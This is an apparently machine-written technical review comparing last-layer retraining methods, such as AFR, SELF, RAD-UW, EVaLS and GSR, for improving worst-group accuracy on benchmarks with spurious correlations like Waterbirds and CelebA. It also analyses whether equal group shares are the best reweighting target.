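Qiu and colleagues built *automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) around mistakes on held-out data. They train a network on 80% of the training set, run it on the other 20%, and record the probability $\hat p_i$ that it gives to the correct class of each example. Each held-out example then gets a fixed weight

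$$\mu_i\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class and $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight the poorly predicted examples get. Finally, they retrain the last layer with these weights. They start from the trained layer instead of a fresh one, and a penalty discourages the new layer from moving far from the old one.

When $\gamma=4.4$, a waterbird on land has an exponential factor of $e^{-0.88}=0.41$ if the network gives it a probability of only 0.2 of being a waterbird. A waterbird on water with a probability of 0.99 has a factor of $e^{-4.36}=0.013$, so the first image counts 32 times as much as the second, although both are waterbirds. The first image counts 107 times as much as a landbird whose correct class has a probability of 0.99, because waterbirds also have a class factor 3.31 times as large.

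At $\gamma=0$ the exponential factor is 1 for every example, and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining. A larger $\gamma$ shifts weight between the groups inside each class:

| Waterbirds group | Share at $\gamma=0$ | Share at $\gamma=4.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 47.5% | 23% |
| landbird, water | 2.5% | 15% |
| waterbird, land | 2.5% | 31% |
| waterbird, water | 47.5% | 31% |

The odds ratio between bird and background falls from about 359 to 1.5. An ideal classifier fitted to groups with these shares would have little reason to use the background. (The classes are no longer equal, since waterbirds now have 62% of the weight.)

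These shares are not quite comparable with those in deep feature reweighting (DFR). Within a group, AFR gives most of the weight to the images that were hardest for the network, whereas DFR weights all images equally. In AFR's held-out fifth of the Waterbirds training set, only about 11 waterbirds on land also carry 31% of the weight. The 959 weighted images therefore provide no more information than about 100 equally weighted ones.

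AFR nevertheless comes close to DFR on most datasets. The DFR figures in the table come from Kirichenko and colleagues, except those for the chest X-rays.

| Dataset | WGA, ERM | WGA, AFR | WGA, DFR | Average, AFR | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 90.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
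| CivilComments, 16 groups | 57.4 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 | 56.0 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |

AFR's 68.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments is not comparable with the 80.4% that class-balanced last-layer retraining (CB-LLR) reached on the merged version.

AFR's Waterbirds result is more impressive than it looks, because DFR had validation images with evenly split backgrounds while AFR used a slice of the skewed training set. LaBonte and colleagues also retrained on a slice of that training set, with class balancing, and reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of only 72.4%. Their slice was smaller, at 5%, and they tuned nothing, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. AFR is also nearly nine points ahead of CB-LLR on MultiNLI, where class labels carry no information about the groups. Some of that lead comes from the penalty that keeps AFR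 close to the trained layer, since its WGA on MultiNLI drops to 71.1% without it.

The chest X-rays are weaker evidence. The task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious attribute is which of two collections an image came from. Healthy patients outnumber those with pneumonia by almost ten to one, but each class is split about evenly between the two collections. Equal class weights alone would therefore bring every group to within two points of a 25% share. Most of the 52-point gain could come from correcting for the rarity of pneumonia rather than from finding hidden groups.

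AFR does not use group labels in training, but Qiu and colleagues use them to choose $\gamma$, the penalty and the stopping point. With no penalty and a fixed 100 steps, raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 4 lowered WGA from 81.1% to 72.1% on CelebA but raised it from 76.2% to 84.4% on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, AFR got nearly its full gain with only about five group-labeled images for tuning, whereas DFR overfitted when trained on so few and did worse than ordinary training.

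### The limit on CelebA

On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ brings the groups close to balance. With $\gamma=0$, blond men have too little weight. With $\gamma=4$, their accuracy improves, but accuracy falls in both non-blond groups because blond women have too much weight. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy and far outnumber blond men, so any rule that upweights mistakes also upweights them.

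A better formula would not solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to assign the weights, giving it only the first network's predicted probabilities and the true class of each photograph. They trained it to minimize

$$\frac14\sum_{g=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{i\in g}w_i-\frac14\Big|$$

which is zero when all four groups have equal weight. Even with the true groups in its training objective, it could not balance them. When Qiu and colleagues instead set the weights from the true groups, retraining the last layer reached a WGA of up to 86%, so the frozen features were good enough.

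In the blond class, for example, a rule of this kind gives the same weight to all photographs with the same prediction. The men's share of the total weight is then an average of their shares at each level of prediction. If men are in the minority at every level, no choice of weights can bring them to half. Women outnumber men by about 16 to 1 in this class, so balance requires some prediction that is 16 times as likely for a blond man as for a blond woman. If the network gets half of the blond men wrong, for instance, women outnumber men among the mistakes once it gets more than about 3% of the blond women wrong.

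(A flexible enough rule could pick out individual photographs by their exact probabilities, so the limit applies only to reasonably smooth rules.)

### Selective last-layer finetuning

LaBonte and colleagues select examples instead of weighting them. Their method, *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), scores every held-out example, keeps the 20, 100 or 500 with the highest scores, and finetunes the existing last layer on them in class-balanced batches. They tried four ways of scoring:

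- *Misclassification*: the loss of the fully trained network.
- *Early-stop misclassification*: the loss of a copy saved early in training.
- *Dropout disagreement*: how much the network's prediction changes when some inputs to its last layer are randomly switched off.
- *Early-stop disagreement*: how much the predictions of the final network and the early copy differ.

The two disagreement scores don't need the correct class, so an engineer has to label only the selected examples.

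They also prove, in a simplified model, that disagreement should be larger on minority examples. The toy bird classifier from earlier shows why. A majority image has the score $y(w_c+w_s)$ and a minority image has $y(w_c-w_s)$, where $w_c$ is the weight on the bird and $w_s$ the weight on the background. The theorem assumes that the two networks have the same features and the same total $w_c+w_s$, but split it differently between the two weights. Suppose the early copy has $w_c=0.4$ and $w_s=0.6$, and the final network has $w_c=0.7$ and $w_s=0.3$. Both give a majority image the score $y$, but the score of a minority image changes from $-0.2y$ to $0.4y$, so the networks disagree only on minority images.

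In general, for a minority and a majority example of the same class with features of equal size, the disagreement on the minority example is larger by

$$b\,\min(|c|,|s|)\,|w_s-w_s'|$$

where $c$ and $s$ are the core and spurious features, $w_s$ and $w_s'$ are the two networks' weights on the spurious one, and $b$ converts scores to probabilities. The result holds whichever network relies more on the shortcut. This matters on CivilComments, where WGA falls during training, so the early copy is not the more biased of the two.

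The theorem compares single examples and does not account for how many examples of each kind there are. This is a serious limitation on CelebA, where blond men made up only 2% of the photographs chosen by early-stop disagreement, compared with 1% of the held-out data.

The next table shows each version's WGA and the worst group's share of the selected examples. For MultiNLI, the share covers two groups, the entailment pairs with a negation and the "neither" pairs with a negation. The shares for random selection are expected values, and the shares for CB-LLR describe the selection before class balancing.

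| Method | CelebA | Share | CivilComments | Share | MultiNLI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLR | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 1% | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 7% | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 2% |
| SELF, random selection | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 1% | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 7% | 65.0 ± 4.0 | 2% |
| Misclassification | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 25% | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 51% | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 4% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 7% | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 37% | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 20% |
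| Dropout disagreement | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 13% | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 13% | 68.7 ± 3.4 | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 2% | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 24% | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 4% |
| DFR | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 25% | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 25% | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 33% |

On Waterbirds every version reached between 91% and 93%, about the same as CB-LLR and DFR.

(LaBonte and colleagues print the shares next to a second set of accuracies, which doesn't always match their main results. Dropout disagreement has 79% on CivilComments in that set instead of 69.9%. The pairing of accuracies and shares above is therefore loose.)

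### Do these results count against group balancing?

The accuracies for CelebA and CivilComments don't follow the shares beside them, so LaBonte and colleagues doubt that group balance alone determines WGA.

The CelebA evidence is weaker than it looks because the shares describe the selected examples before class balancing. If a tenth of the selected photographs showed blond people, blond men, at 2% of the total, would make up a fifth of the blond class, and class-balanced batches would give them 10% of the weight. LaBonte and colleagues do not report how the selected examples divide between the classes, so blond men's share of the weight could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

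Class balancing cannot explain the CivilComments result in the same way. A group that makes up 51% of the selection has between 26% and 50% of the weight after class balancing, which is at least an equal share. Yet worst-group accuracy was only 62.7%, about the same as with no retraining.

The finetuning may, however, have changed the last layer very little. Afterward, the layer still got only 0.4% of the selected comments right. LaBonte and colleagues infer that no last layer can fit such examples unless the features change too, but a linear layer could almost certainly fit them all with enough training, because BERT has 768 features and the selection never exceeds 500 comments. The selected comments were the ones the network had got most wrong, so accuracy would also be near zero if the layer had hardly changed. LaBonte and colleagues tried learning rates down to 0.000001 and kept the setting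 with the best validation WGA. If substantial training on these comments lowered validation WGA, this tuning would have favored a setting that barely trained the layer.

Actually training on mistakes alone would probably do harm here. The training set would contain only toxic comments that look neutral and neutral comments that look toxic, without any ordinary cases. A layer fitted to them learns to treat signs of toxicity as signs of neutrality, and vice versa. On Waterbirds and CelebA, many of the mistakes come from the shortcut, so learning to reverse the evidence behind them does less damage.

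SELF also differs from CB-LLR in that it finetunes the trained layer and uses group labels to choose among at least nine combinations of settings. On CelebA, Seo and Han's ordinary network reached 82.8% with only a well-chosen threshold. Most versions of SELF are within three points of that figure, as is AFR, so tuning could have produced much of their gain on CelebA by finding a good threshold. Comparing them with a version of CB-LLR whose threshold is tuned on the same group labels would settle this.

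### Finding the minority with a deliberately simple classifier

To make the signal stronger, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, fit a linear classifier to the frozen features with a heavy penalty that sets most weights to zero. This classifier should keep only the easiest features, which they expect to be the spurious ones. Their method, RAD-UW (*regularized annotation of domains* with upweighting), treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority and refits the last layer on all the retraining data, with extra weight on those examples.

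Their experiments are especially useful because every method in them starts from the same frozen features. The table gives WGA.

| Refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 87.4 | 44.3 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Class upweighting | 91.4 | 73.9 | 81.5 | 65.1 |
| Misclassification SELF | 92.8 | 83.5 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| RAD-UW | 92.5 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 68.5 |
| Group upweighting | 90.9 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 74.3 |

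On CelebA, class upweighting closes 71% of the gap between the unbalanced refit and group upweighting, the same fraction as in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments. RAD-UW closes 94% of it. On MultiNLI, class upweighting closes none of the gap and RAD-UW closes about a third. A simple classifier's mistakes therefore contain some group information that class labels lack, though on MultiNLI much less than true group labels do.

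On CivilComments, RAD-UW only matches class upweighting, and the two may even be the same method there. A heavily penalized classifier would probably call nearly every comment neutral, so its mistakes would be the toxic comments, and upweighting them would balance the classes. Stromberg and colleagues tried weights from 4 to 10 for the text datasets, a range that includes the class ratio of 7.8.

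They attribute SELF's failure on CivilComments to its class balancing. That is unlikely, because class upweighting on the full retraining set reaches 81.5% in their own table. SELF seems to fail because it trains only on mistakes, whereas RAD-UW and AFR also keep the rest of the data.

Stromberg and colleagues also point out that real group labels contain errors, and that even a low error rate can make a large share of a small group mislabeled. If 5% of the gender labels in the CelebA validation set were wrong, 45% of the people labeled as blond men would be women, because there are so many more blond women to mislabel. In their experiments, errors at this rate lowered the WGA of group upweighting on CelebA from 86.1% to 82.6%, just below RAD-UW. They state that RAD-UW beats group-labeled methods at 5% noise, but group subsetting still had 84.1% at that rate and fell below RAD-UW only at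 10%. The comparison favors RAD-UW somewhat, because they tuned every method on a separate validation set with correct group labels.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

Each of these methods still needs group labels for tuning. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, try to remove that need as well. Their method, EVaLS (*environment-based validation and loss-based sampling*), has two parts:

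1. From each class in one half of the validation set, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest, and retrain the last layer on them.
2. Divide the other half into "environments" according to how the trained network's predictions behave, and choose $k$ and the other settings by the lowest accuracy on any environment.

The low-loss examples stand in for the majority group, so the classifier never trains on mistakes alone. Ghaznavi and colleagues also work out when such a selection can be balanced. They assume that the network's scores within a class follow one normal distribution for the minority, with mean $\mu_{\min}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\min}$, and another for the majority. If the minority's scores are more spread out, some choice of the two tails always gives equal groups. If they are less spread out, the minority's fraction $\varepsilon$ of the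 class must satisfy

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}+\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)}$$

This restates the requirement from the CelebA example that the minority must be at least as common as the majority at some score. The formula guarantees only that suitable tails exist, and they may contain very few examples. EVaLS also takes the same number of examples from both tails, which does not necessarily balance the groups.

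EVaLS had a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. When Ghaznavi and colleagues chose the settings with true group labels instead of inferred environments, the results were 89.4% and 84.6%, so the inferred environments worked about as well for choosing settings. A 2025 workshop version, *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, also describes EVaLS as using no group labels at any stage.

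Environment inference does not work on every kind of dataset. On datasets with a strong shortcut, the minority's share of a class differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the two inferred environments. The difference was only 0.8 points for toxic comments in CivilComments, and one to two points for two of the MultiNLI classes. Such similar environments can't reveal a neglected group, so Ghaznavi and colleagues leave both datasets out of EVaLS's scope.

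Working without group labels can be an advantage when the available labels miss some groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues made images with two shortcuts, style and color, and supplied group labels only for style. When color agreed with the class 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 points lower than when it had labels for both shortcuts. EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better than both DFR and a version of EVaLS tuned with the style labels.

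### Methods from 2026

The newest methods mostly look for the groups while training the whole network. Garg and colleagues keep the division into easy and hard examples in the finished classifier, which they call a *neural classification tree*. Within each class, examples that the network classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch and the rest go to a "hard" branch. The network is then trained to predict the branch as well as the class. The hard branches ended up with 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. An engineer can therefore see whether the network assigns a new image to an easy or a hard branch, which none of the earlier methods allow.

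*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for minority groups in data that the network has already memorized, where loss is of little use. It blurs each training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the minority images but only 7% of the landbirds on land and 4% of the waterbirds on water. Most of the flagged images (293 of 462) still belong to the majority groups because those groups are so large. Giving the flagged and unflagged images of each class equal weight would raise waterbirds on land from 2.5% of the total under class balancing to about 13%, and landbirds on water to about 9%. Retraining the whole network this way raised WGA from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. Partly correcting the group shares therefore gave most of the gain, but this is a single run on one dataset.

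Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest accuracies, in *ProME*. During training, they measure how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's. They split the data at the median of this margin and train the network to do equally well on both halves. The split is crude when minorities are small. On Waterbirds, minority images would make up only about 10% of the low-margin half even if all of them landed there.

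ProME reached a WGA of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments, where DFR reached 70.1%. However, Wang and colleagues finish by fitting a group-balanced last layer on validation data with group labels, as DFR does, so only the earlier training works without group labels. In one comparison, they took the margins either from the network being trained or from a separate, fixed network. Before the final refit, WGA was 78.9% with margins from the network being trained and 69.0% with margins from the fixed one. After the refit, WGA was 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively.

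## Is an equal share for every group the best target?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) gives every group an equal share of the weight, and Hill and colleagues define better group balance as being closer to equal shares. They concede that equal shares may not give the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA), though they say the result is often close. In their experiment on group ratios, WGA on MultiNLI fell as the two groups in each class approached equal size. (The worked examples below are new calculations from published formulas and counts.)

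### Weights learned for each example

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learn the weights from the data. Their method, GSR, uses the examples with group labels only to judge how useful the other examples are, not to fit the last layer.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on 90% of the training set.
2. Refit the last layer on the other 10%, with equal weights at first and a penalty on large parameters.
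3. Measure each group's loss on half of the validation set, which has group labels.
4. Estimate how a small increase in each retraining example's weight would change those losses. Raise the weights of examples that would lower them, paying most attention to the groups with the highest loss.
5. Refit with the new weights, and repeat 50 or 100 times. Keep the last layer with the best WGA on the other half of the validation set.

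The fourth step uses an *influence function*. For retraining example $i$ and group $g$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_g}{\partial w_i}=-\nabla L_g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$$

where $w_i$ is the example's weight, $\ell_i$ is its loss, $L_g$ is the group's average loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted retraining loss. The product is negative when fitting the example would also help the group. $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in each direction. For a whole ResNet-50 this matrix would take two petabytes, but for a last layer it is small, and the penalty guarantees a single best solution, which makes the formula exact. When Qiao and colleagues left $H$ out, WGA was 5.4 points lower on Waterbirds and 3.8 points lower on MultiNLI.

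The learned weights favored the minority groups and generally reduced the majority groups' totals, but they did not give the groups equal shares. Weights also varied widely within each group. When Qiao and colleagues corrupted the class labels of up to 40% of the retraining examples, WGA barely fell. On Waterbirds, nearly all the mislabeled minority images got weights close to zero, whereas group balancing would have given them the same extra weight as the correctly labeled ones.

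| Dataset | WGA, DFR | WGA, GSR | Average, DFR | Average, GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| MultiNLI | 74.7 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| CivilComments, 16 groups | 70.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| MetaShift | 71.4 | 78.2 | 89.7 | 87.9 |

Learned weights don't improve on equal shares for Waterbirds or CelebA. They do better on the other three datasets, with some loss of average accuracy, although the MetaShift result varied by four points between runs.

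These gains may come from something other than unequal group shares. DFR discards data to make the groups equal in size, which leaves 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI, while GSR retrains on 20,617. GSR also adjusts the weight of every example, so it could gain by giving more weight to better examples within each group.

### Why equal shares can give unequal accuracy

Equal shares may not be the best target when groups differ in more than size. For example, suppose a classifier scores photographs for blondness and applies a single threshold. One group of non-blond people has an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one group of blond people has an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If each group has half the weight, the threshold with the lowest error is about 1.4, which gives 92% accuracy on the non-blond group and 86% on the blond group.

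A threshold of 1.2 would give both groups 88.5% accuracy, but it would be the best threshold only if the blond group had 60% of the weight. In this model, equal accuracy requires each group's share of the weight to be proportional to its standard deviation, so the more varied group needs more than half.

A smaller share can work better when a group's data is noisy, because extra weight on the group also falls on its mislabeled or misleading examples. Hill and colleagues suggest this is why WGA collapsed on MultiNLI when they upweighted small groups while training the whole network. They did not measure the noise, so this explanation is a guess.

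Groups also differ in difficulty. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity have the lowest accuracy even though they are the larger group in their class. Giving such a group more weight can move the decision boundary in its favor, but it can't add information that the features lack.

### Minority groups' features vary more

In their 2024 paper on class balancing, LaBonte and colleagues measured how much the last-layer features vary within each group. For group $g$, with $n_g$ examples, feature vectors $z_i$ and mean $\bar z_g$, the covariance matrix is

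$$\Sigma_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}(z_i-\bar z_g)(z_i-\bar z_g)^\top$$

Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1^{(g)}$, is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. The *intra-class spectral norm ratio* compares the minority and majority groups of class $y$:

$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1^{(\text{minority in }y)}}{\lambda_1^{(\text{majority in }y)}}$$

They trained small networks on the four benchmarks, using the best form of class balancing for each. The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except for the non-blond class in one CelebA run. The two groups in that class are almost equal in size. The features of minority groups therefore vary more than those of majority groups even after class balancing.

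In most cases, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments this held in every run. But with only two or three classes per dataset, the two would often match by chance, and repeated runs on the same data add little independent evidence. The finding is also an association, and LaBonte and colleagues say only that the difference in spread "may exacerbate" the differences in accuracy.

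The groups with the largest eigenvalues did not always have the lowest accuracy. The direction of greatest variation may also be irrelevant to telling the classes apart. Small samples also tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue, and if LaBonte and colleagues used the training images, their estimate for waterbirds on land came from only 56 images.

The ratio also doesn't determine how much weight a minority group should have. In the blondness example, the best threshold depends on the spread of groups in *different* classes, while $\rho^{(y)}$ compares groups in the same class. The pattern is less regular across classes. In CivilComments, for example, the majority group of the toxic class has larger eigenvalues than the minority group of the neutral class.

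### Theory for small retraining sets

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data are limited, an equal share can be too much weight for a small group, because giving a few examples large weights makes the trained model depend heavily on which examples happened to be sampled.

They analyze a linear regression with two groups that have the same features, slopes and noise, and differ only in their intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ be the first group's share of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ its share of the data on which the model will be judged. For a large sample, the share of the training weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

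$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,p_{\text{te}}+\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,p_{\text{tr}},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_1-a_0)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The best share always lies between the natural one and the target. Take a group that makes up 10% of the training data and should count for 50%, with 99 features and with both $\sigma^2$ and the difference between the intercepts equal to 1. Its best share is 46% with 10,000 examples, but only 29% with 1,000.

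This result is about average error over the two groups. The share that minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors is 50% in this example, with either sample size. A lower share would reduce the variance, but the added bias would hurt the small group more than the lower variance would help it. Scarce data is therefore a weaker argument against equal shares when the goal is worst-group performance.

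In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues find that a small retraining set can call for *more* than equal weight on the rare examples. They study classes instead of groups, and look for the weight that minimizes the error on the worst class. Their model has two classes with round Gaussian features of equal spread, a last layer fitted by squared error, and many features and examples in a fixed ratio $\delta=d/n$ below 1. If the rare class is a fraction $\pi$ of the data, its best weight relative to the common class is

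$$\omega^*=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}=\frac{2(1-\pi)-\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual class-balancing weight, and the second is a correction that grows as data become scarcer. (The proof that this weight is optimal also assumes that raising a class's weight always lowers its own error and raises the other's, as it did in their simulations.)

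With $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, class balancing would use a weight of 4, but the formula gives 7. The weight must be higher because a last layer with many features can partly fit the heavily weighted examples through noise, which reduces their effect on the decision threshold. In this case, a weight of 7 has the effect of a weight of 4.

The formula holds only when $\delta<2\pi$, that is, when the number of rare-class examples is more than half the number of features. With fewer examples, no finite weight can make the two classes equally accurate.

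The correction makes little difference in this example. Stromberg and colleagues use the same example, with the class means four standard deviations apart, and describe the gain over ordinary class balancing as strong. But by their own equations, raising the weight from 4 to 7 improves worst-class accuracy by less than 0.2 points, to 94.5%. Discarding data to equalize the classes would lower it to 90.9%, so in this model keeping all the data matters more than finding the exact weight.

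The number of features to use in the formula is also hard to determine. With all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the formula gives a weight of about 15 for blond people in half of the CelebA validation set, far above the usual 5.5. But Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions held 99% of the variation in the features in their CelebA task, classifying straight hair. With three dimensions, the formula gives 5.5 again. In their experiments, the larger weight helped most clearly when the last layer had only 20 retraining examples.

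Holstege and colleagues test equal group shares more cleanly than GSR does, because they change only the group weights. They start from equal shares and adjust them to reduce the loss on held-out data, keeping the frozen features and the penalty the same. WGA rose from 82.6% to 85.4% on Waterbirds, from 85.7% to 87.0% on CelebA and from 72.1% to 76.1% on a two-class version of MultiNLI. But with subsampling on CelebA, the adjusted shares lowered WGA from 87.6% to 83.3%. We cannot tell from these accuracies whether the better shares gave the minorities less weight, as the theory predicts, or more.

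### Why accuracy fell on MultiNLI

Hill and colleagues cite Qiao and colleagues to explain the fall, writing that the best balance for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. Qiao and colleagues make a weaker claim, that better models do not necessarily come from weighting groups equally. Their results make Hill and colleagues' explanation plausible, and the four-point gain that Holstege and colleagues found on the two-class version supports it.

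A shortage of data alone would not explain the fall. Hill and colleagues changed the group ratio by discarding examples while keeping the total constant, so every remaining example had the same weight. Under these conditions, the variance in Holstege and colleagues' regression model is the same at every ratio, and equal shares remain the best choice. The groups must therefore differ in something the model assumes is the same for both, such as the noise. If sentence pairs with a negation are noisier or harder to learn from, replacing ordinary pairs with them could make the whole classifier worse.

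The same effect could explain why group balancing lowered WGA on MultiNLI by 2.9 points in Dharmasiri and colleagues' coreset experiments. Neither team tested this explanation directly, for instance by measuring label errors in each group.

Equal group shares can overshoot the best balance and still work much better than the natural shares. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 experiments, DFR's WGA on MultiNLI was about six points higher than an unbalanced refit's. The best shares for this dataset are probably between natural and equal.

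### Balancing as a direction

It is therefore safer to use "implicit group balancing" to mean moving toward equal shares than to mean reaching them exactly. Moving toward equal shares can raise WGA even when exactly equal shares are not optimal. On CelebA, class balancing leaves blond men so far below an equal share that the exact target hardly matters. On CivilComments, it takes toxic comments that mention an identity slightly past an equal share. It is unclear whether that small excess helps or harms, and the distance from an equal share can't settle the question.

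This also weakens Hill and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their ratio experiment, that DFR probably sets an upper limit on the WGA of any last-layer method that does not use group labels. If equal shares are not optimal, such a method could in principle do better than DFR. On MultiNLI, one version of SELF did better, although it used group labels to choose its settings.
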